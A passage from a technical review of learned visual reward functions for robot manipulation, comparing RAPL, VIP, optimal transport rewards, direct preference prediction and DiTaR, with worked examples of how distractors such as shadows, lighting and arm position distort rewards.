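Suppose again that an encoder has two outputs, one for how far a drawer is open and one for how dark the table looks, and that each video is a single final frame. The best video shows a closed drawer and a bright table, at (0, 0). The second-best shows a drawer almost closed under a shadow, at (1, 3). The worst shows a wide-open drawer and a bright table, at (3, 0). The second-best video is 3.16 from the best, while the worst is only 3 away, so the formula gives the person's ranking a probability of 0.46, slightly worse than a coin toss. If training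 shrinks the darkness output to a tenth of its size, the second-best video moves to (1, 0.3), which is 1.04 from the best. The worst video stays at 3, so the probability rises to 0.88.

In principle, training on human rankings can make the encoder less sensitive to a distractor. A shadow that comes and goes regardless of the ranking makes the encoder's predictions of the rankings worse, so training reduces the shadow's influence on the distances between embeddings. This works only if the shadow varies across the ranked videos. If they were all filmed before noon, the rankings would provide no information about the effects of afternoon sun.

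RAPL's formula closely resembles R3M's time-contrast loss. Proponents of the two methods disagree mainly about where the labels should come from. In R3M, the choice of which frame should be closer is based on timing, while in RAPL a person decides which video should be closer.

In simulation, Tian and colleagues started from ResNet-18, a small image network trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with one that outputs 32 numbers, and trained only that layer. The new layer takes 512 inputs, so the rankings set about 16,400 weights and left roughly 11 million unchanged. A single linear layer can strengthen, weaken or combine the features the network already computes, but it can't create new ones. If those features don't encode whether a bag is crushed, no number of rankings could make this layer respond to it. ResNet-18 also had no training on frame order, so RAPL in these tests is an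 alternative to R3M and VIP, not a correction applied to them.

The simulated rankings came from a program that sorted videos by the true reward without error. The researchers had arranged the pool of videos so that good, middling and bad attempts were about equally common. A real user's recordings wouldn't come arranged this way, because sorting them requires the reward the method is trying to learn. A simulated arm trained with 150 rankings pushed two objects together in about 70% of test attempts. The rate was about 65% with 100 rankings, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25.

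### Matching the robot's video to an expert's

The distance d between two videos comes from optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to match one collection of items to another. Here the items are frames. In a video of T frames, each frame carries a weight of 1/T. A transport plan μ specifies how much of the weight of frame t in one video goes to frame t′ in the other, and all the weight has to go somewhere. The cost c of a match is the distance between the two frames' embeddings, for example their cosine distance. The distance between the videos is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

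d(i, j) = min over μ: Σₜ Σₜ′ c( φ(oᵢᵗ), φ(oⱼᵗ′) ) · μₜ,ₜ′

This distance is correct without the minus sign that the 2024 paper puts in front of it. The minus sign would place similar videos far apart and reverse the probability formula.

Suppose the robot's video and the expert's video each have two frames. The robot's first frame has a mismatch of 0.1 with the expert's first frame and 0.8 with the second. The robot's second frame has mismatches of 0.7 and 0.2 with the same two frames. Each frame carries half the weight, so matching the frames in order gives a total of 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, while matching them crosswise gives 0.75. The distance between the videos is the smaller total, 0.15. Finding the exact best matching is slow for long videos, so Tian and colleagues use the Sinkhorn algorithm, which quickly finds a slightly smoothed version of it.

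The reward for each frame of the robot's video is minus its share of the cost, where μ* is the cheapest plan and o₊ is the expert's video:

r(oᵗ) = −Σₜ′ c( φ(oᵗ), φ(o₊ᵗ′) ) · μ*ₜ,ₜ′

In the example, the rewards for the two frames are −0.05 and −0.10, which add up to −0.15, the negative of the distance between the videos. If later rewards are not discounted, the robot is therefore trained to reduce the same kind of distance that the rankings shaped.

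An optimal transport reward counts every frame, unlike a goal-distance reward, and a frame with the cup above the espresso machine has no close match in a demonstration that goes round it. The ability to penalise that route therefore comes partly from the transport formula, whatever the encoder. But the encoder still matters, because the reward can't penalise the route if the embeddings don't register where the cup is. Tian and colleagues credit the encoder with most of the benefit, since no other encoder they tried with the same kind of reward got much beyond 10% in the task of pushing objects together.

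Unlike TCN's reward, optimal transport also doesn't require the robot to match the demonstrator's timing. But it ignores the order of frames, so the same images in reverse would earn the same total reward. The reward also can't be computed until an attempt ends, because the optimal plan depends on all the attempt's frames.

The method takes more human effort than the rankings alone, because it also needs expert demonstrations. In the simulated experiments, the reward compared each attempt with the closest match among 10 demonstrations. These can be plain video without a record of the robot's commands. Tian and colleagues see this as an advantage over earlier optimal transport rewards, which tuned the encoder by training it to predict recorded actions. Using plain video also makes it easier to transfer a reward between robots. In simulation, they tuned the encoder on videos of a Franka arm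 and used it to train a Kuka arm, which did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

### Direct reward prediction

A more common approach trains a network on the rankings to output a reward score. Tian and colleagues label this baseline RLHF, for reinforcement learning from human feedback, although RAPL also learns from human feedback. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula. The network predicts a reward r̂ for each moment of two clips, A and B, and the Bradley-Terry model compares the totals:

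P(A preferred to B) = e^(Σr̂(A)) / ( e^(Σr̂(A)) + e^(Σr̂(B)) )

If the totals are 5 and 3, the model gives clip A a 0.88 probability of being chosen. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the person's.

In this formula, the score can be any number the network produces. RAPL restricts it to the negative distance from an expert's video. This leaves fewer possible reward functions, so training should require fewer human rankings. The restriction also caps the reward at zero, so an unfamiliar image can't score higher than a perfect match.

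With this restriction, however, a robot can't score above its expert, and it loses reward for an equally good solution that looks different from the expert's unless the encoder represents the two similarly. Direct reward prediction can compute a reward without demonstrations and score each image as soon as it arrives.

Luu and colleagues write that learning a good reward this way often takes hundreds to thousands of comparisons. In their simulated tests, direct prediction needed roughly 50 to 100 labels for hopping and walking, and around 1,000 for manipulation, for policies to match those trained on the true reward. The reward network in those tests received the simulator's exact state, so the need for many labels doesn't come only from vision, and a better encoder wouldn't necessarily eliminate it.

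### Twenty rankings on a real robot

The 2023 experiments did not include real users or real robots. Tian, Wu and colleagues added both in 2024, using a Franka arm and three tasks that depended on how the arm handled each object. The arm had to pick up a cup by its handle without touching the inside, lift a bag of chips by its edges without crushing the chips, and hold a fork by its handle while placing it gently in a bowl.

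For each task, the researchers first trained a diffusion policy on 100 demonstrations showing several ways of doing the job. This kind of network generates motions by gradually refining random noise. The user then ranked videos of the trained robot 20 times. The researchers used those rankings to tune RAPL's encoder, and used the resulting reward to generate 200 synthetic rankings of other attempts. They then used the synthetic rankings for direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred motion in each pair more likely and the other less likely, without trial and error.

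The table shows the share of 15 random arrangements of each task in which the user graded the robot's behaviour as good rather than bad. The second column of scores comes from a policy tuned on 100 human rankings. The last two columns come from policies tuned with rewards from direct prediction.

| Task | Before tuning | 100 rankings by hand | RAPL, 20 rankings | Direct prediction, 20 rankings | Direct prediction, 60 rankings |
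|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chip bag | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

RAPL matched the hand-made rankings on average, doing better on the cup and the bag but worse on the fork. Direct prediction with the same 20 rankings left the robot no better on average than before tuning. That comparison is the best support for using scarce feedback to tune the encoder, although the margins of error are wide with 15 attempts per task.

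Tian and colleagues report that RAPL uses five times less human preference data, comparing its 20 rankings with the 100 made by hand. This doesn't mean that direct prediction needs five times as many rankings as RAPL. They gave it at most three times as many, and with that set it came within one or two attempts of RAPL on the cup. They also didn't tune a policy directly on 20 or 40 hand-made rankings, so fewer than 100 may be enough. RAPL's policy learned from 200 rankings, twice as many as the policy it matched, although the computer did most of the ranking.

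The experiment shows that RAPL can learn a preference from a real person. It gives less evidence about distractors, because the researchers didn't change the lighting or background while holding the task fixed. It was also an easy test of the reward, like VIP's test on recorded demonstrations, because the reward only had to sort attempts that an existing policy had already produced.

### Where later methods put the rankings

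*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 reward models and mentions RAPL only in passing, as an example of "preference-aligned features". The survey's catalogue covers methods that use CLIP or a later large model. RAPL uses neither, so its absence from the catalogue is weak evidence about its influence. The section on rewards learned from preferences covers methods that learn a score for each item, the approach RAPL was meant to improve on.

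Like the hardware study, *FDPP* (2025) tunes diffusion policies to human preferences, but its method differs. It trains a reward function on the rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, then improves the policy by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, point out that people often can't say which of two attempts is better overall, a difficulty that also applies to RAPL. For example, a robot moving toast to a plate might use its fingers instead of the spatula in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another. Torne and colleagues let people name their own criteria and compare attempts on each one. For the toast task, they collected 295 pairs of videos and more than 1,477 judgments under 41 labels. A language-conditioned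 reward model trained on such judgments produced policies that beat the next-best method by an average of 38 percentage points on four real-robot tasks. RAPL's three-way ranking forces hygiene and dropping into a single order, so the encoder has to treat the attempt with the fault the person minded less as closer to perfect.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) takes the opposite approach to RAPL. Its encoder learns from unlabelled recordings by predicting how the robot's state will change at the next step. The researchers then freeze the encoder and use human preferences only to fit the part that turns its features into a reward, with a separate version for each group of similar users. They argue that one person's labels are too few and too noisy to shape the features. However, the method takes states and actions as input instead of images, so it does not have to determine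 which parts of an image matter.

Luu and colleagues also keep the video encoder frozen, but they use a few labelled clips to infer preferences for thousands of unlabelled ones. The encoder turns each clip into one embedding, and optimal transport matches the labelled clips to the unlabelled ones. If one clip in an unlabelled pair resembles clips that people preferred and the other resembles clips that they rejected, the first is labelled as preferred. The expanded set is then used to train an ordinary reward function.

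In simulated manipulation, 10 labelled pairs alone gave an average success rate of 31.0%, and extending those labels to a pool of 50,000 unlabelled pairs raised it to 67.6%. A program supplied the labels in simulation. With five labels from a person, a physical arm lifted a banana in 8 of 10 attempts, against 5 of 10 when the labels were not extended. This seriously challenges the claim that scarce feedback should be used to tune the encoder, since a fixed encoder with no preference training worked with even fewer labels. However, Luu and colleagues did not compare their method with RAPL, and their tasks depended more on whether the robot succeeded than on how it did so.

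They also tested distractors on two of the simulated tasks by changing the lighting, textures or background in the unlabelled clips. Average success ranged from 73.6% to 81.6%, compared with 77.6% in the original scenes. The reward score in those tests used the simulator's state, so a distractor could make the borrowed labels less accurate but couldn't directly change the reward.

*Robometer* uses rankings at a much larger scale by not requiring new human judgments. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) assembled more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people, and built comparisons automatically by pairing successes with failures, attempts at the right task with attempts at a different one, and normal clips with partly reversed ones. Robometer also learns from frame order, so the two sources of labels can be combined. But the comparisons concern how well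 an attempt completes the instruction, so two successful attempts at moving the cups would both count as complete, whichever way the robot went round the kitchen.

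## Why training on time can preserve irrelevant features

Training on frame order doesn't teach an encoder to discount a shadow that moves steadily as the task advances, because the shadow's position also helps predict the order. Training on human rankings can correct this.

Imagine an encoder that outputs a single number,

e = w·x + (1 − w)·b

where x is progress on the task, b is the position of a drifting shadow, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the task. In every training video, x and b rise together from 0 to 1. The output e then also rises from 0 to 1 at the same pace, whatever the value of w. An encoder that follows only the task (w = 1) and one that follows only the shadow (w = 0) produce the same embedding for every frame. The losses behind TCN, R3M, VIP and LIV depend on the frames only through their embeddings, so every w fits equally well.

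The difference appears when a robot uses the encoder as its reward function. Suppose w = 0.5 and the goal image has x and b both at 1. If the robot stands still while the shadow moves from 0.2 to 0.8, it earns 0.3 because the embedding moves 0.3 closer to the goal. If the shadow stayed still, the robot would have to complete 60% of the task to earn the same reward.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that, for any feature of the input, an encoder that ignores it and another that distinguishes its values can both reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss. R3M's time-contrast term is a loss of this type. A low training loss is therefore no evidence that an encoder has kept the right features. The proof doesn't show which of the two encoders training will produce.

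The jumps and plateaus that Zhang and colleagues describe in real tasks can make the loss lower for an encoder that follows the shadow than for one that follows the task. Suppose that over four frames the task progresses through 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, while the shadow moves evenly through 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If both encoders are scaled so that the first frame lies at a distance of 3 from the last, VIP's loss is about 0.31 for the encoder that follows the task and 0.04 for the one that follows the shadow. The difference comes from the middle step, where the task makes no progress, because VIP's loss penalises an encoder when the distance to the last frame does not fall.

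### A mismatch that never changes

A distractor can also weaken the reward without moving. Suppose the owner photographs the finished task in the morning and the robot works in the afternoon, so the brightness of the counter differs from the goal image throughout. VIP measures straight-line distance, which combines separate features by Pythagoras' theorem. If the task distance is 1.0 and nothing else differs, halving the task distance earns a reward of 0.5. If an unrelated feature such as brightness differs by 2, the total distance falls only from √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 to √(0.5² + 2²) = 2.06, and the same progress earns about 0.17. Finishing the task earns only another 0.06, so the reward is weakest near completion.

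The mismatch also makes the reward more sensitive to further changes in the same feature. If the robot stands still at a task distance of 1.0 while the brightness difference shrinks from 2 to 1.8, it earns 0.18, slightly more than it earned for halving the task distance. If the brightness had matched the goal image, a 0.2 shift in brightness would have changed the distance by only 0.02. Using a goal image from the same scene and time of day therefore also reduces this sensitivity.

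Whether a fixed mismatch cancels out depends on the distance formula. It cancels in the one-number encoder, as long as the current image stays on the same side of the goal, because it adds the same amount to the distance before and after each step. It would also cancel if the reward used squared distances, since (1 + 4) − (0.25 + 4) is 0.75, the same as 1 − 0.25. It doesn't cancel under VIP's formula, but the images stay in the same order, so a planner that picks the best of several candidate movements would make the same choice if nothing else varied.

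The size of the reward matters more for methods that learn from it directly. In their real-robot tests, Ma and colleagues weighted each recorded step by e^(τR), where R is the reward and τ is a constant. Shrinking every reward makes these weights more equal, which brings the method closer to plain copying.

A distractor that changes and then returns to its starting value cancels out of the undiscounted total reward, but it still affects the rewards for the steps in between.

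### Fixed backgrounds and slow drift

The shadow example shows that an irrelevant feature can satisfy a loss, but not that a network will learn it. The closest controlled evidence comes from joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a different family of video models. In a JEPA, one network encodes each frame and a second learns to predict the next frame's embedding.

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) describes how a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) can reach zero total loss with an embedding that contains nothing about what moved. The encoder copies a fixed background pattern into the embedding, and the predictor passes its input through unchanged. The prediction is always right because the background is the same in the next frame. JEPA training also includes terms to stop the encoder from giving every image the same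 embedding, but backgrounds that differ from video to video satisfy those terms too.

To test whether training ends up near this solution, the researchers trained on a million 17-frame sequences of a moving dot, then tried to read the dot's position from the embeddings. This worked when the background noise changed at every frame but failed when the noise stayed fixed within each sequence, even after they tuned the training settings for each noise level. A model trained to reconstruct the images worked with fixed noise at all but the highest brightness.

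In frame-order training, a fixed background adds nothing to the distance between two frames of the same clip, so it can't make the distance to the goal fall. But it can help separate a clip from other videos, because one kitchen's tiles differ from another's. R3M's loss directly pushes away a frame from another video. VIP's loss does so more weakly. Ma and colleagues add three pairs of neighbouring frames from other videos to the second term of the loss. If both frames in a pair are at distance D from the goal, the exponent is 1 + 0.98D − D, or 1 − 0.02D, so the loss falls slowly as D grows.

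Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, tested the choice of comparison frames separately, using the moving dot and real video of a swinging pendulum. When the comparison frames came from other videos, fixed noise raised the error in recovering the dot's position or the pendulum's angle towards that of random guessing. Without noise, the pendulum embeddings formed a ring that tracked the angle, but fixed noise broke it into clusters, one for each video. When the comparison frames came from the same video, the error stayed close to that of a network trained on the correct answers.

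That change did not fully deal with drift. In the dot tests, the largest remaining errors came from noise that changed over roughly the length of a clip, as a moving shadow might. Such noise changes enough between frames to tell them apart, but slowly enough to be predictable. Longer clips reduced the error.

The same reasoning, applied to the form of each loss, gives a different result for each of the four encoders below. Neither study trained these encoders, so the effects are plausible but unmeasured for them.

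| Encoder | Where the comparison frames come from | Feature fixed within a clip | Feature drifting through a clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCN, two cameras | The same recording | No help; penalised if it differs between cameras | Can lower the loss |
| R3M | The same clip and another video | Can lower the loss | Can lower the loss |
| VIP | The same clip and other videos | Can lower the loss slightly | Can lower the loss |
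| LIV | The same clip, plus the last frames of other clips | Can lower the loss if it helps predict the description | Can lower the loss |

### Features that displace others

An encoder that kept the shadow alongside the cup would be bad enough. In some experiments, an easy feature drives a harder one out.

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, trained image networks to give two altered copies of the same picture similar embeddings. Each picture contained two handwritten digits, one always 20 pixels across and the other between 20 and 80. With both at 20 pixels, a simple classifier working from the embeddings recognised the first digit 98.7% of the time. With the second at 80 pixels, accuracy on the first fell to 20.3%, close to the 17% of an untrained network, though another training setting gave 39.9%. A network trained with labels stayed at about 99%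 on both digits. The setup resembles a robot arm in front of a small cup, although these were still images and the digits carried no information about each other.

Chen and colleagues find that training an encoder to match altered copies of an image depends heavily on how researchers alter the copies. For example, randomly changing the colours of each copy makes colour a poor way to match them. R3M and VIP use random crops, but they crop all the frames of a clip in the same way, so the crops don't train the encoder to ignore framing or lighting that the frames share.

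Displacement also occurs in video models. *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a JEPA on a version of Pong and measured how well a second network could recover each part of the game from the embeddings. An error of 1 is no better than guessing the average. With default settings, the error was 0.003 for the slowly changing score and 0.999 for the ball. An untrained encoder had an error of only 0.14 for the ball, so training had removed information the encoder had at the start. The embedding had 192 numbers and the game's state needs only six, so lack of space doesn't explain the loss.

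Tuning the settings largely fixed Pong but not two more complicated games. In one, the error for a jumping dinosaur fell to about 0.1 early in training and then rose back to 1.0, with no sign of the problem in the training loss. Karmann and colleagues also put fixed wood-grain backgrounds into four control tasks. On average, a planner succeeded in 20.4% of attempts with the default model and 81.8% with their method, which also trains on the differences between successive frames.

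Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, prove that an ideally trained JEPA selects the set of features whose current values give the most information about that set's next values. These models therefore don't just prefer slow features. A traffic light that changes at random can be selected because it helps predict whether a cyclist will stop. In their experiments with artificial image sequences, strengthening the link between one pair of images improved the encoding of that pair and weakened the encoding of another pair whose link had not changed. By analogy, a highly predictable distractor could cause the encoder to encode a cup less well, even if the cup had become no harder to predict.

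The theory also suggests why a predictive model would keep information about the robot's arm, since the arm's present position helps predict where the cup will go next. Levy and colleagues extend this to models that receive the robot's actions as input, which they expect to favour whatever the robot affects. They did not test real actions, and *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports a contrary result. Its model received the actions that moved one of two balls, while the other ball moved by itself. Distances between embeddings had a correlation of 0.40 with changes in the uncontrolled ball's position and essentially zero with changes in the controlled ball's position.

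### How far varied video helps

Ma and colleagues rely on varied video for a general measure of progress, and it does help the one-number encoder. If the shadow variable rises in half the videos and falls in the other half, mixing it with task progress distorts the distances in the videos where it falls, so training pushes w towards 1.

Real encoders can represent more features at once. VIP, for example, outputs 1,024 numbers, so it can represent the shadow separately from the task. Its loss measures the distance from a frame to the last frame of the same clip. Whether a shadow deepens or fades over the clip, it gets steadily closer to how it looks in that last frame. The encoder can therefore still use the shadow to measure progress when the training clips include shadows that change in different directions. Clips with a still shadow do not discourage this either, because the shadow then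 adds nothing to the distance. Only clips in which the shadow moves back and forth discourage the encoder from using it.

VIP's proof guarantees that the distance falls along a perfect path, but it doesn't restrict which visible features produce the fall, so irrelevant features could still contribute.

In practice, viewpoint and hand position are probably more common shortcuts than sunlight. The Ego4D clips used for R3M and VIP have only 10 to 150 frames, so a shadow would rarely move far during a clip, but the wearer's head and hands move in many of them.

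TCN's second camera partly solves the viewpoint problem, but R3M, VIP and LIV were trained without one. The second camera does not train the encoder to ignore a hand, because the hand appears in both views.

R3M's text descriptions could also help. A description such as "putting the apple on the plate" encourages the encoder to represent the apple and the plate, because a shadow can't substitute for them. However, the network that scores the text can learn to ignore the embedding dimensions that encode the shadow, while the distance between embeddings still includes them. The text may therefore add useful features without making the distance less sensitive to irrelevant ones.

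R3M's compactness penalty has the opposite limitation. It penalizes storing two redundant features more than storing one, but it has no term for relevance. If the shadow and the task always move together, the encoder can reduce the penalty by dropping either one. Nair and colleagues tested the text alignment and the penalty only for imitation, so their effect on distractor sensitivity in a distance-based reward is unknown.

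### Why the hand survives

More video should weaken an accidental correlation, such as one between a shadow and a sinkful of dishes. But the link between a hand and the object it moves is causal, so most additional video will show it too. The hand and the cup reach the rack together, and they still move together when the clip is played backwards. To separate them, an encoder needs footage of hands that move without achieving anything, or of different hand movements that produce the same result.

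A robot's gripper could then play the role of the human hand. This would produce arm fixation rather than distractor sensitivity, though both would come from the same gap in the training signal. The argument makes arm fixation plausible for the four encoders, but confirming it would require measurements on robot images.

*Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (Bui, Pippos and Dayoub, 2026) shows a similar effect in JEPA-style models trained on simulated robot play. In one example, a robot has to put a cube in a drawer. The ordinary embedding distance gives a better score to a movement that copies the arm's pose in the goal image but leaves the cube behind than to one that grasps the cube.

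The researchers' remedy is to keep only the directions of the embedding that change most slowly. In one of their models, a linear readout of the cube's position still had a correlation of 0.95 with the true position after this step, compared with 0.47 for the arm. The researchers then used distance to the goal to choose among eight candidate action sequences. Using the slow directions raised success by an average of 7.2 percentage points across 15 combinations of policy and task, compared with 1.3 for the full embedding. The researchers trained each model only once, but the slow directions raised success in 14 of the 15 combinations and lowered it in none.

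Slow features were the distractors in the moving-dot experiments, but in this simulator they are relevant to the task because objects mostly stay put until the robot moves them, while the arm moves all the time. Whether keeping the slow features helps also depends on the encoder. With DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on internet photographs, the slow directions did not separate the arm from the objects, and using them lowered success by 8.5 points. Bui and colleagues warn that where the lighting changes or other things move on their own, keeping the slow features could preserve distractors and discard parts of the task that change quickly.

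## Tests in which the reward responded to something other than the task

Hands and objects move together in most household video, so an encoder trained on it may reward a robot for moving its arm to the right place even if the object doesn't move. Verghese and Atkeson saw this happen on a physical robot while testing their own reward, which leaves the arm out of the calculation, against VIP as a baseline. Their experiments didn't vary the lighting, background or camera during training, so they provide evidence about arm fixation but very little about distractors.

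### A reward computed from the objects

For a task such as opening a microwave, Verghese and Atkeson gather clips of people doing it from Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS. Off-the-shelf software outlines the microwave in each frame and follows a grid of points through the clip. A network then learns to predict where each point will be in the next frame. After the robot makes an attempt, the same software tracks the points on its microwave. If p is the predicted movement of a point and q the observed movement, the point earns

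max( p·q / (‖p‖‖q‖), 0 )

The reward is the cosine of the angle between a point's predicted and actual movements, with negative values replaced by zero. It is 1 for a point that moves in the predicted direction, 0.71 for one that moves at 45 degrees to it, and 0 for one that moves backwards. Because the reward depends only on direction, a door that opens slowly produces as much reward per step as one that opens quickly. Moving the arm alone produces no reward, because the tracked points are on the microwave.

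In early tests with this reward, the robot kept handling the object instead of finishing the task, because finishing ended the attempt and stopped the reward. Verghese and Atkeson fixed this by subtracting 1 from every reward, which gives the robot a reason to finish quickly.

The training scheme was the same for every reward. A policy first learned to copy a few demonstrations. It was then frozen, and reinforcement learning added corrections, so the reward could improve or spoil behaviour that already worked some of the time.

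Verghese and Atkeson trained policies on two tasks in the Franka Kitchen simulator, with 20 demonstrations and eight repetitions of 300,000 steps. On the cabinet task, policies trained with VIP did about as well as those trained with the new reward or with a hand-written reward that used the simulator's exact state. On the microwave task, VIP did clearly worse than both, while the new reward did about as well as the hand-written one. Across 50 successful demonstrations, VIP's reward was consistently off in certain states, and Verghese and Atkeson think this led the robot into dead ends. VIP still did better on the microwave task than RoboReward, which scores only the attempt as a whole, so a biased reward at every step can evidently be more useful than a single score at the end.

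The hardware tests involved much less practice. A Franka arm started from 10 demonstrations of each task and practised for 100 attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes. Verghese and Atkeson repeated this three times for each reward and tested every final policy 20 times. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Task | Starting policy | After training with VIP | After training with the object-motion reward |
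|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45.0 | 23.3 | 76.7 |
| Fold a cloth | 45.0 | 8.3 | 73.3 |
| Wipe a counter | 40.0 | 21.7 | 56.7 |

Results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. With 20 trials per run, only one set of individual results fits the published averages and standard deviations. In that set, VIP's three microwave runs ended at 0%, 10% and 60%, and its cloth runs at 0%, 0% and 25%. The object-motion reward's microwave runs ended at 60%, 70% and 100%. VIP's best microwave run beat the starting policy but only matched the object-motion reward's worst. Across all three tasks, eight of VIP's nine runs finished below the starting policy, and all nine of the object-motion reward's runs finished above it. Three runs per task is a small sample, but such a consistent split is unlikely to be luck.

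It is less clear how much of the decline VIP's reward caused. The corrections start out random, and in simulation every method at first did worse than the policy it was meant to improve. With only 100 attempts, a robot might not recover from that initial drop under any weak reward. The hardware study had no run with a plain success signal, which would have shown how far performance falls when the reward is merely uninformative.

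### The cloth and the microwave handle

Two episodes give more direct evidence about what VIP was rewarding. In one, a cloth run, the robot skipped the first corner, moved straight to the gripper's position in the goal image and stopped. Verghese and Atkeson conclude that the reward had "fixated on the robot's position".

The goal-distance formula encourages this shortcut, because fetching the first corner moves the gripper away from its position in the goal image and may lower the reward before raising it. Training also discounted later rewards slightly, which favours the quicker route.

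In one attempt at the microwave task, the robot missed the handle but pulled back as if it were holding it, so the door never moved. The object-motion reward gave the attempt nothing, while VIP's reward still gave it some credit. This difference also affected the value function, the robot's learned estimate of the reward still to come. After the miss, the estimate dropped under the object-motion reward but stayed moderately high under VIP.

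Both are cases of arm fixation. Nothing irrelevant in the background changed, and the owner's preferences about how to open a microwave or fold a cloth played no role. Verghese and Atkeson think such false credit probably explains why success under VIP rose and then fell during training. That explanation fits the microwave episode well, but they show the two rewards side by side for only one successful and one failed attempt.

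In *RARM*, a second laboratory (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when it compared one successful attempt at folding a shirt with one failed attempt. An attempt scored a point each time the reward model's estimate of progress rose above its previous maximum. With VIP, the failed attempt scored 82% as many points as the successful one. Three methods built on large vision-language models did no better, with 84% for Robo-Dopamine, 88% for Robometer and 97% for GVL. The laboratory's own method gave 50%.

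The scoring rule ignores the size of each rise, so a model could collect many points during the failure from a series of tiny rises in estimated progress. The 82% therefore isn't the reward VIP would have given. The comparison also doesn't show what VIP was responding to, which might have been the arms or cloth that really was partly folded. It shows that VIP detected failure poorly, and arm fixation is only one possible cause.

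Newer models make the microwave mistake too. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that tried to open a drawer but failed to grasp the handle, leaving the drawer shut. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a vision-language model trained for robotics, scored this attempt 5 out of 5. It gave 2 out of 5 to an attempt that did open the drawer. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate errors, so they don't show how often such errors occur. The model doesn't use a goal photograph or measure distance between embeddings, so arm fixation can evidently arise without either.

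Broader testing supports this. Liang and colleagues' survey of reward models includes a benchmark built from 1,117 videos of real robots, with a set of comparisons in which the robot makes the right motion without the intended effect. They tested 27 evaluators and found that step-by-step scores followed the course of an attempt more closely than the state of the task. None of the evaluators indicated when the part of the scene needed to judge success wasn't visible to the camera. These results make it harder to attribute VIP's errors to goal-distance rewards alone, or to expect a newer model to be free of them.

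### Rewards that moved with the camera and the light

Measuring distractor sensitivity requires changing the scene while holding the task fixed. Li and colleagues did this for four reward methods, including their own, DiTaR, which tries to separate the relevant part of a video from the rest before computing a reward.

The separation takes two stages. Before the first, a frozen video-compression network turns a five-frame clip into an earlier part and a later part. In the first stage, an encoder produces a small code, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the later part from the earlier part, the code and the written instruction. Because the code is small and the instruction already describes the task, training pushes the code towards encoding what the instruction leaves out, such as the camera angle.

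In the second stage, Li and colleagues freeze that encoder and the decoder and remove the instruction. A second encoder replaces the instruction with a code derived from the video. To keep the reconstruction accurate, this code must contain the task information that the instruction used to supply. DiTaR bases its reward on this code.

Another network learns to predict how the task-relevant code normally develops, given the preceding frames and the instruction. A clip with prediction error e gets a compatibility score of exp(−e), and the reward is the change in this score over four steps. If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.2 over those steps, the score rises from 0.61 to 0.82 and the robot earns 0.21. The robot therefore earns reward when its behaviour comes to look more like normal execution of the task, and the method uses no goal photograph.

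This definition of relevance depends on the instruction. "Put the cups in the rack" doesn't mention an espresso machine, so training does little to make the second code record whether a cup passed over it. The method could therefore discard the information needed to follow a preference about the cup's path, along with the shadows.

Policies trained with DiTaR succeeded much more often than those trained with other learned rewards. Li and colleagues added each learned reward to a sparse success signal and an exploration bonus. Over 12 MetaWorld tasks, average success was 94.3% with DiTaR, 65.2% with ReWiND, 39.9% with VIPER, and 13.1% with Diffusion Reward, which uses the uncertainty of a video-generation model. It was 56.8% without any learned reward, so adding VIPER or Diffusion Reward lowered success. In four tasks from ManiSkill, another simulator, success was 87.5% with DiTaR, 74.6% with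 no learned reward, and at most 55.0% with any other learned reward.

A policy was also trained for each reward, using the same 150 physical-robot demonstrations relabeled with that reward. In 10 trials on each of three tasks, the policies succeeded 83.3% of the time with DiTaR, 43.3% with ReWiND, 26.7% with Diffusion Reward and 16.7% with VIPER.

These policy results aren't evidence about distractors, because the simulated training used the benchmarks' ordinary scenes. DiTaR could have done better because its reward tracked the task more closely in an unchanging scene. When Li and colleagues replaced the separated code with one from an ordinary compression network, success on MetaWorld fell from 94.3% to 67.2%. But that network also learned without the written instructions, so the drop may reflect missing task information as much as added irrelevant detail.

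The test with altered camera angles and lighting is more informative. The table shows how much the reward changed, in percent, first for MetaWorld and then for videos of real robots.

| Change to the video | DiTaR | Diffusion Reward | VIPER | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | 24.3 / 4.2 | 42.8 / 32.3 | 44.6 / 10.2 | 59.5 / 60.8 |
| Camera turned by 8° | 28.3 / 4.3 | 44.7 / 34.7 | 40.9 / 16.1 | 55.0 / 30.0 |
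| Heavy lighting change | 19.4 / 1.6 | 39.3 / 21.0 | 49.7 / 29.5 | 30.1 / 10.2 |

These results show considerable distractor sensitivity. DiTaR's reward changed least in every row, though much more in simulation than on videos of real robots. In ManiSkill, filming the same attempt from a second camera changed DiTaR's reward by 3.2% and ReWiND's by 18.5%.

The percentages should be compared across methods with care, because they depend on where zero falls on each reward's scale. If a lighting change raises an average reward from 1 to 1.5, the change is 50%. Adding 9 to every reward turns the same shift into one from 10 to 10.5, or 5%, although a robot working in attempts of fixed length would learn the same behaviour from both. VIPER's reward changed by 314% in one example with a zoomed camera, but it comes from the likelihood of a video, for which zero has no special meaning.

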